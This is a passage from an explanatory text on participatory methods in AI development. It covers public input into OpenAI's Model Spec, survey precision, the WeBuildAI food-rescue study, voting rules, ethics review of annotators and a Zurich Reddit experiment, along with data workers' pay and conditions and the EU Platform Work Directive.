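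OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It separated clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the higher-ranking rules. The reviewers considered risks that someone ranking four answers cannot see. For example, a participant may judge a single politically persuasive answer harmless, but the company has to consider the same request from millions of accounts. OpenAI made a similar point about erotica, which participants had judged without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

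These reasons for caution are sensible, but a company can find a similar reason to reject nearly any change it dislikes. The exercise had a formula for measuring disagreement and a procedure for drafting proposals, but no rule requiring OpenAI to adopt a proposal with enough support. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The exercise therefore counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, despite its size and the public release of its data.

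In January 2026, OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which paired contested prompts with explicit criteria drawn from a crowd, so that researchers can inspect why people preferred one answer to another. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings outside the sample used to build them. A reviewer can use such data to tell whether people disliked an answer for its politics or its tone, but still has to choose between criteria that conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In the 2025 exercise the public could suggest changes, but to have control it would also need the power to insist on them.

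### What a thousand people can settle

A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people estimates the share of a population that agrees with a statement to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. That is precise enough to find out that most adults in a country dislike a default setting, or that a company has misjudged public opinion.

Precision falls quickly when a project divides its sample. Each participant in the Polis exercise voted on only some of the 275 statements, so the average statement received at most about 140 votes. Even with random sampling, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The OpenAI exercise covered more countries but had fewer people in each. If about 670 participants lived outside the United States, the other 18 countries averaged 37 each, and a result for one of them could be off by 16 points. People who join online panels may also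 differ from those who do not, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

Small minorities are even harder to represent in a survey. If one forum user in 200 receives repeated threats, a random sample of 1,000 users would include about five who do. Those five can describe their experiences, but a percentage based on their answers would be highly unreliable. If the team recruits more of these users separately, it should decide in advance how much weight to give their answers.

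A sample from one country also cannot represent users elsewhere. Huang and colleagues say this about their own constitution, and they do not claim that it represents the will of the US public. Even a perfect sample would only estimate what people think, so a 90% vote among forum users would not settle whether the councillor should have to put up with threats.

### Letting participants set the model's priorities

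Surveys leave engineers to translate participants' statements into software. Participants can do more of this themselves if the team lets them make modelling choices. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery shops to organisations that distribute it. Each dispatcher chose recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier places would be fairer but might mean longer drives.

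The researchers worked for a year with staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, and paid them $10 an hour. Of the 23 people who initially took part, 15 completed all the individual sessions. The researchers had used earlier interviews to select eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the date of a recipient's last donation. Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which recipient in each pair should get the food.

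From these choices, software estimated how much each factor mattered to that person. Participant *i*'s weights form a list βᵢ, and a recipient with characteristics *x* gets the score βᵢ · *x*, the sum of each characteristic multiplied by its weight. The method assumes that a person's judgement varies randomly around this score, and finds the weights that best explain the choices. In a later session, participants could write their own scoring rules. They compared the learned model with their own rules on 50 new pairs and picked the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten of the 15 picked the learned model.

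Comparing pairs and writing rules sometimes brought out different priorities in the same person. One staff member favoured travel time when comparing pairs, which reminded her of her daily work, but poverty and income when writing rules. She chose the model based on pairs because she found it more practical. A participant from a recipient organisation thought policy should follow from principles, so he rejected his learned model even though it predicted 90% of his choices and his own rules predicted 76%. The choice of method can affect what people appear to want. The exercise at least let participants notice and revise their answers, and 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

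For every donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With *m* recipients, a recipient gets *m* − 1 points from each model that ranks it first, *m* − 2 from each that ranks it second, and so on down to zero, and the one with the most points comes first. All but one of the participants asked thought that votes should depend on a person's role. Averaging their proposals gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because only three staff members took part, each had about 15% of the total, about five times as much as a participant from a recipient organisation.

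Lee and colleagues tested the resulting algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. It spread the food much more evenly than the dispatchers had. The half of recipient organisations that got the least received about 20% of donations instead of 5%. The typical donation went to a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip was 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. This was a simulation run before deployment, and in practice recipients might turn down food or volunteers might refuse certain trips.

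Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but during the exercise one staff member began to doubt this when she saw the volunteers' models. Many participants came to trust the organisation more. But one volunteer trusted it less, because the staff's models put little weight on poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her.

Among the cases here, *WeBuildAI* had the most complete decision rule. It specified how to combine conflicting rankings and how much each group counted, and participants helped set those weights. The software then showed a dispatcher the top 12 recipients with the reasons for their ranking, and the dispatcher made the final choice. Almost all participants wanted a person to keep that role. But the people who eat the food had no vote, and a fair rule for combining votes could not make up for their absence. The non-profit had no contact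 details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

### Choosing among pipelines

The food project let people decide how much each factor mattered, but participants can also choose how engineers prepare the data and test the model. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked the public about eight such decisions for a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. Four decisions concerned the model, such as which racial groups to keep in the training data and whether to use race and sex as inputs, and together they allow 16,352 different models. The other four concerned testing and raise the number of combinations to 784,896.

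The researchers described each decision in plain language and offered between two and nine options. They recruited through a music website, where visitors also played a game of guessing whether AI had composed a tune, and 517 people answered at least one question. For each question, fewer than 10% said they did not understand it, although many skipped questions or preferred not to answer. The researchers had tried to describe different kinds of model but found it too hard, so they offered only a "simple" and a "more complex" one. The team that writes the options holds much of the power in this method, because people cannot choose an option that the team has left out or simplified away.

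About half the participants chose to keep all the racial groups, out of 511 possible combinations. Published research is often less inclusive. An earlier review of 59 studies that used a well-known dataset on reoffending found that 53 had reduced race to two groups by leaving people out or combining groups. But the second most popular answer in the new survey was to use data from white people only. Participants were also somewhat more likely to include a group if they belonged to it. A plain vote could therefore produce a discriminatory model, depending on who votes, so a team should remove unlawful or discriminatory options before voting begins.

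Participants split almost exactly in half over which error matters more when comparing the model's fairness across racial groups. The options were to compare sensitivity (the share of people with insurance whom the model identifies) or precision (the share of people it identifies who really have insurance). The researchers kept both measures. For the other testing decisions, they adopted the most popular answers, which also matched what they considered good practice.

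They then built all 16,352 models. The most popular one came close to the best available compromise between accuracy and fairness, so neither could have been improved much further without reducing the other. Teams could use such votes to discard unpopular options before paying to build them. But the researchers worked out how to use the votes partly after seeing them, which is acceptable in a study of a hypothetical system. In a real project, a team could do the same and treat a question as settled only when it liked the majority's answer. Most participants also had no stake in the outcome, and many lived outside the United States.

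### Writing the rule before the vote

Even when everyone agrees that the vote should decide, the voting rule can change the winner. Suppose the forum's panel of 100 posters is deciding what happens to a comment during an appeal. The comment can stay visible, carry a warning, or be hidden until a moderator reviews it. Fifty-five posters rank visible first, warning second and hidden third, while the other 45 rank warning first, hidden second and visible third.

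If the company counts only first choices, "visible" beats "warning" by 55 to 45. Under the Borda rule, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, "warning" gets 145 points, "visible" 110 and "hidden" 45. Both results are defensible, since the first gives the majority what it most wants and the second favours an option that nobody ranks last. If the company chooses the rule after seeing the ballots, it can choose which option wins.

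The team also needs a rule for when the targets' definition of abuse flags more comments than the moderators have agreed to review. For example, possible threats might go to the front of the queue while milder comments wait until the next day. This keeps the company's promises to both groups, and posters can see that it makes decisions slower. The team can run the whole procedure on invented answers and show participants the outcome, so that they can object to the rule before the first real vote.

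## Ethical review before people are studied or asked to label

Before the forum's team recruits anyone, someone outside the project should check what the team plans to do to them. In universities and hospitals, an ethics board reviews research involving people before it starts. Its members read the research plan, the consent form and whatever participants will see. They can approve the study, require changes or reject it. In the United States, this board is called an institutional review board (IRB).

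The American system of ethical review grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972. Government doctors withheld treatment from hundreds of black men with syphilis to observe how the disease progressed. In response, the Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respecting people's own decisions, limiting harm while increasing benefit, and sharing the burdens and rewards of research fairly. Federal agencies apply these principles through regulations called the Common Rule.

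### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule binds institutions that accept federal research money and others that have agreed to follow it. It covers only research with human subjects, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it. Talking to someone is an interaction, and changing their surroundings for the research is an intervention. People are also human subjects if researchers work with identifiable private information about them, even without contacting them.

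Many low-risk studies are exempt from full review, but Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) explain in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that only the review board can certify an exemption. A team bound by the rule therefore has to submit its study even when it seems clearly exempt.

Labelling is hard to classify because a label can be information about the annotator as well as about the item labelled. If an annotator marks "someone should shut her up" as a threat, her label describes the comment but also shows what she finds threatening. For Kaushik and colleagues, whether she counts as a human subject depends on which of these the researchers analyse. Some crowdsourcing studies are clearly about the workers. In one example Kaushik and colleagues give, researchers had each worker write seven truths and seven lies, recorded the workers' age and gender,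 and analysed how deception varied with both. But when workers mark the nouns and verbs in a text to train a grammar model, the researchers learn nothing about them that matters to the study.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that such workers are not human subjects because they do the same work as researchers. In small projects, researchers often label the data themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them human subjects. The task should be classified the same way whoever does it, so a paid worker who takes it over has joined the research team. She supplies labels that are not about her. If supplying information were enough to make someone a human subject, every laboratory member would be one, since colleagues constantly give each other information that ends up in the research.

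Boards disagree on this. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside the definition. Loyola University's board counts any project that will be public and gathers data from participants through interviews, surveys or similar methods. The same labelling task might need approval at one institution but not the other.

Some researchers want the definition to cover all crowdworkers. McKee (2023) argues in *Human Participants in AI Research* that this would give annotators oversight that could protect their wellbeing. Kaushik and colleagues would leave that protection to the rules on employment and workplace safety. This division is coherent, but many crowdworkers have no employment contract. An annotator who reads death threats all day is doing a job, as the comparison with researchers shows, but an ethics board may be the only outsider who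 would check the conditions of that job.

The legal definition also has a loophole. One team could collect labels, publish them with anonymous worker numbers and analyse only the items. A second team could then download the file and analyse the workers without interacting with them or having identifiable information. Neither team may need review, although a single team that did both would. In a similar case, Geva and colleagues used public question-answering datasets to train a model to predict which worker had written a given text. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the definition, so that a team planning to publish such a file would have to go to the board first. A team could still keep the file private and split the work into two applications, so Kaushik and colleagues also want boards to review all the planned studies together.

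### What separate labels reveal about annotators

A majority label contains almost no information about any one annotator. The forum's team may also keep each annotator's individual labels, along with their age, gender and ethnicity, to check whether some groups recognise threats that others miss. The team then has a record of how each person judges remarks about race, religion and politics. Once it analyses that record, it is studying its annotators, who may have agreed only to label comments.

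People can still be identified from data after their names are removed. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018) describes the usual attack, in which someone merges the data with another dataset that has names and some of the same attributes. The risk is greatest for people with rare combinations of attributes. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of software that anonymises text, gives the example of a 30-year-old female chief executive, who is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one.

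Suppose the forum's company hires 60 annotators and records their age in six bands, their gender in three categories and their ethnicity in five groups. There are 90 possible combinations, so several annotators will probably have one that nobody else shares. A supervisor at the outside firm could look up the only Asian woman over 60 and read every judgement she made. Some published data are at least as sensitive. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) brings together eight public datasets with individual annotators' labels, one of which records whether each annotator is a Muslim immigrant.

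Technical measures can reduce the risk. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), which models individual annotators' opinions, suggests investigating differential privacy, a technique that adds controlled random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person. A larger pool of annotators also helps. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) modelled 5,002 annotators, compared with 18 and 82 in earlier work. It cautions that a team also has to combine the individual predictions effectively, which the paper did not test.

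Consent is still necessary. For *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgements about how similar faces look, annotators agreed to have their age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity published, and the researchers replaced their Mechanical Turk identifiers with random ones. The forum's company could ask each person separately whether she agrees to label comments, to have her own answers analysed, and to have them released. She should be able to refuse the analysis and the release and still keep the work.

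The company should also ask whether it needs each attribute. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns that collecting demographic data by default can invade people's privacy, and that less sensitive information may reveal more about their experience. A team that wants annotators who understand coded insults may learn more by asking whether they have worked as moderators than by asking about their religion. Separate records do help privacy in one way, because the team can find and delete an annotator's answers if she withdraws.

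### How often researchers report a review

Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, measured how often AI papers that used crowdworkers disclosed an ethics review. They searched the accepted papers of two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, for terms such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk", checked the matches by hand, and kept papers that had collected new data through crowdsourcing. They compared these with papers mentioning Mechanical Turk from Springer's AI and psychology journals and from CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers.

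| Venue and years | Papers | Ethics review | Pay | Consent | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–22 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% | 9% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–21 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% | 25% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% | 62% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% | 90% |

The percentages are the shares of papers that disclosed each item, so some researchers may have had a review without mentioning it. Part of the gap comes from subject matter, because 95% of the psychology papers studied the workers' own behaviour and only 15% of the NeurIPS papers did. Among behavioural studies alone, 73% in psychology, 45% at NeurIPS and none of the nine at ICLR reported a review. Disclosure in AI was also rising, so including AI papers from as early as 2018 widens the gap with the psychology papers, which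 are from 2021.

Specific questions seem to work better than general appeals. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors with a question about pay, and the share of papers disclosing pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year. The checklist also had a question about ethics review, but the share of papers disclosing a review barely changed, from 18% to 19%. Perhaps researchers could easily look up what they had paid but had no review to report because they had never requested one.

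McKee later had a language model read every paper from NeurIPS for 2021–22 and from AAAI, another large AI conference, for 2021–23. Among papers that collected original data from people, 54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI reported an independent review. McKee counted all research with human participants, not only crowdsourcing, so the NeurIPS figure is not evidence of a sudden improvement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on 2,667 annotation tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. It found that reporting had improved overall, but papers still often left out pay and demographics.

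Ethics disclosures can also be an unreliable guide to whether research was reviewed. NeurIPS requires authors to state whether their paper describes the risks to participants and whether a board approved the research. *MemArena* (2026) answers "Yes" but explains that the raters were unpaid, the risk was minimal and the team sought no review. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), which also had no review for a similar rating task, answers "No". *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) answers "N/A" because its annotation was "innocuous". Counting the "Yes" answers would put *MemArena* in the same group as *VADB* (2025), whose annotation work a named board had approved.

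*PaperCritic* (2026) shows that a proper disclosure takes only a few lines. It reports that the work complied with the institution's ethics guidelines and that participants received £46 to £69 for about two to three hours, gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. Many researchers put in less effort. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" answer to be poor or in bad faith, and some were blank.

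### Reviewing the effects on society

Under US rules, an institutional review board (IRB) should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. An IRB could therefore review the forum's labelling study properly by checking how the team treats its annotators, without considering the councillor or anyone else the finished classifier will fail to protect.

Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Applicants for grants from the university's AI institute had to write a short statement about their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and about the design choices that would reduce those risks. After the institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two academics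 from different fields read each one and sent comments. The institute released the money only after the researchers had completed the process, though it kept the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. Panellists told one team building AI tutors that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to test the tutors with diverse groups and consult experts in educational equity. Another team, working on stress sensors for workplaces, promised to explain the importance of its privacy features in all its papers. That is a weak safeguard, because an employer can read the papers and still buy a sensor without those features.

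Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey afterwards. Of these respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The share reporting an influence was 67% among those whom the panel had asked to respond, but only six of them answered the survey. In interviews about 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change, and six more expected changes because their work was at an early stage. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes before the review, and a few applicants had chosen the programme because of the review. The results are good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review, but it is still unknown whether it prevented any harm.

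Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants, reports that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024. Bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In 26%, the panel saw a risk of excluding affected communities from the design. The original panel itself consisted entirely of academics, and Bernstein and colleagues call its lack of community stakeholders an obvious limitation.

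### What conferences require in 2026

Funders can ask for changes before a study begins, but conferences review finished work. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors who interact directly with participants in their research must go through their institution's review process. If the institution has none, they can use an informal equivalent, such as a review by peers. Crowdworkers must get at least the minimum hourly rate of the region where they work. Anyone who builds a dataset from real people's data should obtain those people's explicit consent or explain why this was impossible. The conference can reject a paper or revoke its publication for violations.

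In practice, ethics review at NeurIPS is mostly advisory. Ethics reviewers mainly read papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged, and recommend ways to reduce the risks (NeurIPS, 2026). The programme committee makes the decision and rarely rejects a paper on ethical grounds. A team whose paper is flagged can usually add a paragraph about risks, but it is too late to ask annotators for consent before they label the data.

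The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, has authors fill in a checklist of 23 questions. Five concern people who took part: the instructions they received, their recruitment and pay, their consent, any ethics approval, and their demographics. McKee notes that the ACL separates annotators from human subjects. But ICLR's code gives annotators as an example of human subjects, so a crowdworker's status can depend on where the researchers send their paper. FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, avoids this problem by telling reviewers in its guidelines (FAccT, 2026) to look out for improper treatment of "human subjects or data annotators", including unfair pay.

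### Companies with no duty to ask

The forum's company takes no federal money, so the Common Rule does not apply to it unless it has agreed to follow it. Privacy and employment law may still apply, but the company may have no duty to submit its plans for independent review. McKee is particularly concerned about companies because their commercial interests can conflict with their responsibilities to participants, and because some have people sign confidentiality agreements that may make them afraid to report a risk.

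Some companies set up their own reviews. Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013, which considers communities and societies as well as individuals. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a review before giving teams something they need, such as permission to hire, much as Stanford requires one for grants. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* recommends following IRB practices even where no board has jurisdiction. For a study on the forum, the company could appoint three reviewers, including one from outside the company, and let them delay the study. They would review it before it starts, separately from any internal approval for releasing the product.

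### An approved experiment on Reddit

A review board's approval does not guarantee that a study respects the people in it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly tested how persuasive AI-written comments were on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. *The Express Tribune* (2025) put the number of these comments at more than 1,700. The bots' comments included invented personal histories, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a moderator's complaint that one bot claimed to be a sexual assault survivor. Moderators also said the researchers had tried to work out users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views.

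iAfrica reported that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. In their instructions to the AI models, the researchers falsely stated that users had given informed consent. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment until it was over.

Unlike labellers, whose status is ambiguous, these users would clearly have been human subjects under the American definition, because the researchers intervened in their conversations and measured whether they changed their minds. In an email to the moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. They also had a scientific reason for secrecy, since people may react differently to a comment if they know a machine wrote it. But they could have recruited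 volunteers who agreed in advance to some deception, although the setting would have been less natural. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on its users.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission, told the research magazine Horizons that people who take part in a study are providing a service, and that researchers must therefore inform them of even low risks. After the moderators complained, the university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, 9to5Mac reported. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. These measures may discourage other teams from deceiving users, but they came after the users in this study had been deceived.

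Researchers can experiment on an online community openly. For a 2026 study of how AI affects peer review, NeurIPS included only reviewers who consented and papers whose authors consented. It replaced all identities with random strings and gave participants the contact details of the responsible IRB. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that advance approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that boards should also examine studies afterwards. On Reddit, such a review could have compared the approved plan with the comments the bots posted.

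### Three studies on the forum

Suppose the forum's company plans three studies with a university that follows the Common Rule. In one, annotators label public comments. The team intends to keep every annotator's answers and compare them by demographic group, which makes this a study of annotators, so it should go to the board before anyone labels a comment. If the team instead kept only majority labels and analysed only the comments, the annotators would not be human subjects on Kaushik and colleagues' reading. The people who wrote the comments probably aren't human subjects either, because the comments are public and the definition covers private information.

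A survey of annotators' attitudes, for example about free speech, clearly has human subjects. It may qualify for an exemption if the annotators agree to take part and nobody can readily trace their answers. But the answers could be traceable if the outside firm keeps a list matching the persistent annotator numbers to names. The survey might still be exempt if disclosing the answers could not damage anyone's job or reputation, but that is doubtful for political opinions, and the board has to decide.

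The last study needs the closest review because it is an intervention. It randomly assigns users to one of two moderation rules, and the one that sends fewer comments to the moderators could leave a real threat online. Users have not agreed to take part, so the study does not qualify for the exemption for harmless behavioural experiments. If the company ran the test alone, just to choose a setting, it might have no legal duty to get a review. The danger to the councillor would be the same, so the company should still have its own reviewers examine the test.

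For all three studies, a reviewer should ask:

- Who could get hurt, including people who are not taking part?
- What will the team analyse, now and later, and could anyone use the data to study the annotators?
- Do participants know what the work is for, and can they refuse without losing pay or access?
- If the team won't ask for consent, why can't it answer its question another way, and when will it tell people?
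- Does anyone have a unique combination of attributes in the data, and who can match numbers to names?
- Until when can a participant withdraw and have her data deleted?
- Do the forum's moderators know about the study, and does it follow the forum's own rules?
- What would make the team stop early, and who can order it to stop?
- When will the team report back on what it actually did?

These questions would probably change the design of the moderation test. The team could first run both rules on old comments, which exposes nobody to a new threat and may already show that one rule is worse. If the team still needed a live test, it could ask for volunteers and have moderators check every comment that either rule flags as a possible threat, whichever group the user is in.

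## Hiring annotators and designing their task

An ethics board can check whether annotators may refuse a study, but their daily working conditions depend on the contract between the forum's company and the outside firm that hires them. The company sets the price and the deadline, and usually writes the instructions. The firm decides how much of the price reaches the annotators and what happens to them when there is nothing to label. These terms also affect the labels, because annotators who lose money when they stop to think will do so less often.

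### Pay and unpaid time

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Data workers include annotators, content moderators and people who test models. The respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

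They also worked unpaid hours. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% were paid for this time. More than half got no pay for the tests they took to qualify for work. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns $11.76 an hour. Independent contractors had a higher median wage, $20.50, but 56% of them trained without pay, and the US minimum wage does not apply to them.

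The researchers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and the union organises these workers, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. But the respondents worked for 28 vendors, so the problems are not limited to one firm.

Reports from other countries describe similar or worse terms. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour standards* reports a survey of more than 750 online workers in 100 countries, in which 31% had gone unpaid for some work and 38% had been paid late. The survey covered online gig work in general, including translation. Dias's *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026) puts average pay for small data tasks in Brazil below $2 an hour. GIZ, the German development agency, reports in *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) that many data workers in South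 Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa have very short contracts and no written terms.

### Secrecy, suspension and distress

Annotators often don't know who they are working for. Dias spent a year mapping platforms that offer data tasks and found many projects with only a nickname and a brief description. One of them, "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. Workers who accept a task often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which stops them from discussing the task elsewhere, even to ask a colleague at another firm whether the pay is normal.

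Work can also stop without warning. In the US survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. One former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, logged in and found a notice about breaking community guidelines. Support replied with what looked like a template email. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the account restored, which suggests that an automated system had flagged it and nobody had checked. The platform Remotasks closed thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024, according to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces.

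Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores online labour platforms, rated 16 platforms and found evidence at eight of them of a proper process for decisions that affect workers. Only three earned the further point for equity in management.

Some annotators work with violent or sexual material all day. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who labelled pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day in Kenya and then worked a second job posing as a chatbot in sexual conversations. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. In the US survey, 62% of respondents had no mental-health support from their employer, and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive work. Employers had asked 70% to sign a consent form for such content. Most could opt out, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign, and one interviewee feared that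 opting out would leave them with no tasks.

The forum's plan lets annotators skip any comment. But if the firm pays by the comment, each skip costs the annotator money, and those who need the money most will keep reading. The firm therefore has to pay annotators for their time if it gives them the right to skip.

### Organising and the companies' replies

The firm that employs annotators may have little power to improve their terms. In March 2026 the Dutch non-profit SOMO identified at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, 2026). As Dias reports, SOMO found cases where one big client accounted for 48% of a data firm's profits, while the clients keep several suppliers (18 in Amazon's case) and can move between them. A supplier in that position can hardly refuse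 a low price, so annotators' complaints may be better directed at the client.

Workers have won some changes. Pay for raters who judge Google's search results rose in 2023 from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, contractors who work on Google's help pages through the consultancy Accenture signed a collective contract that bans software for tracking keystrokes and mouse movements and gives them 30 days' notice of layoffs. But Google ended its contract with Appen, one of the largest annotation firms, after US workers demanded the rise to $14. The loss of that contract shows the risk for workers whose employer depends on one client, though the timing doesn't prove that Google was retaliating.

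Nineteen workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany have carried out studies for the Data Workers' Inquiry. One examined how Amazon's Mechanical Turk pays workers in gift cards instead of money, which makes those in unstable economies more dependent on the platform. These studies cannot show how common a problem is, but they identify problems that an outside researcher might not think to ask about. Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental-health care and an end to harsh NDAs. Fairwork's (2025) assessment of the outsourcing firm Sama reports that 35 workers went to court against a draft business law that they regard as legalising exploitation.

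In late November 2026, more than 100 people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, which plans to connect groups of data workers internationally and hold a congress in autumn 2027. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that Data Workers United is encouraged by new works councils at TikTok and two outsourcing firms in Germany, and by the first strikes by content moderators in Spain. A philanthropic organisation funds it, so it does not yet depend on members' fees.

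Companies dispute parts of this account. Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling, and Fairwork (2025) lists changes that Appen made during the assessment. Scale AI emphasised that people choose when and how much they work, which many respondents to the US survey also value, particularly those with disabilities or children to look after. After an earlier round of Fairwork scores, the head of the research platform Prolific told TIME that some of the criteria did not fit a platform for research participants. The Partnership on AI has published sourcing guidelines for companies that buy data work, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that no major technology company had implemented the recommended policies.

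### What European law requires

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, into national law. It applies to digital labour platforms, which organise individuals' paid work at a client's request through a website or app, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The work can be done online, so the directive covers annotation as well as food delivery. It protects people who work in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it covers an annotator in Lisbon who labels for an American platform but not one in Nairobi who labels for a German platform. An annotation firm whose employees work in an office under human supervisors may fall outside the definition of a platform.

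If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. National law determines what counts as control, so the same annotator could have a stronger case in one country than in another. Self-employed people also get some protection. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform has to give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it must answer within two weeks. Leaving the Outlier worker without an answer for three months would have broken these rules. Platforms also have to let workers contact each other privately. But the directive sets no rate of pay, so a self-employed annotator can still earn less than the minimum wage.

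### Specialists who write grading criteria

Chatbot developers increasingly need judgements that most annotators can't make, such as whether a suggested dose is safe. They therefore recruit doctors, lawyers and other professionals, and often ask them to write a rubric, which lists the criteria a good answer should meet and the points each is worth. A model then uses the rubric to score new answers. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

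Writing a rubric is a good use of an expert's time, because a rubric written in an hour can be used to grade thousands of answers. Like a chatbot's constitution, a rubric is also easier to debate than a preference given without reasons. But if the expert leaves something out, no answer will be graded on it. For example, a physician might forget to give points for telling a frightened patient what to do overnight, and nobody involved has the patient's point of view unless the developer also invites patients.

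A professional qualification also doesn't guarantee that annotators will be treated as professionals. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton, about to start a PhD in literature, who was attracted by an Outlier advertisement. In the US interviews, a worker with a PhD said the company had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them nearly the same tasks as everybody else. A reviewer without business expertise marked down a business specialist's answers. Google used to encourage raters to skip answers that needed specialist knowledge they lacked, but in late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood. Some specialists may also be helping to automate their own jobs. One analyst was training a model to make hiring decisions in place of recruiters.

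### How bad terms damage labels

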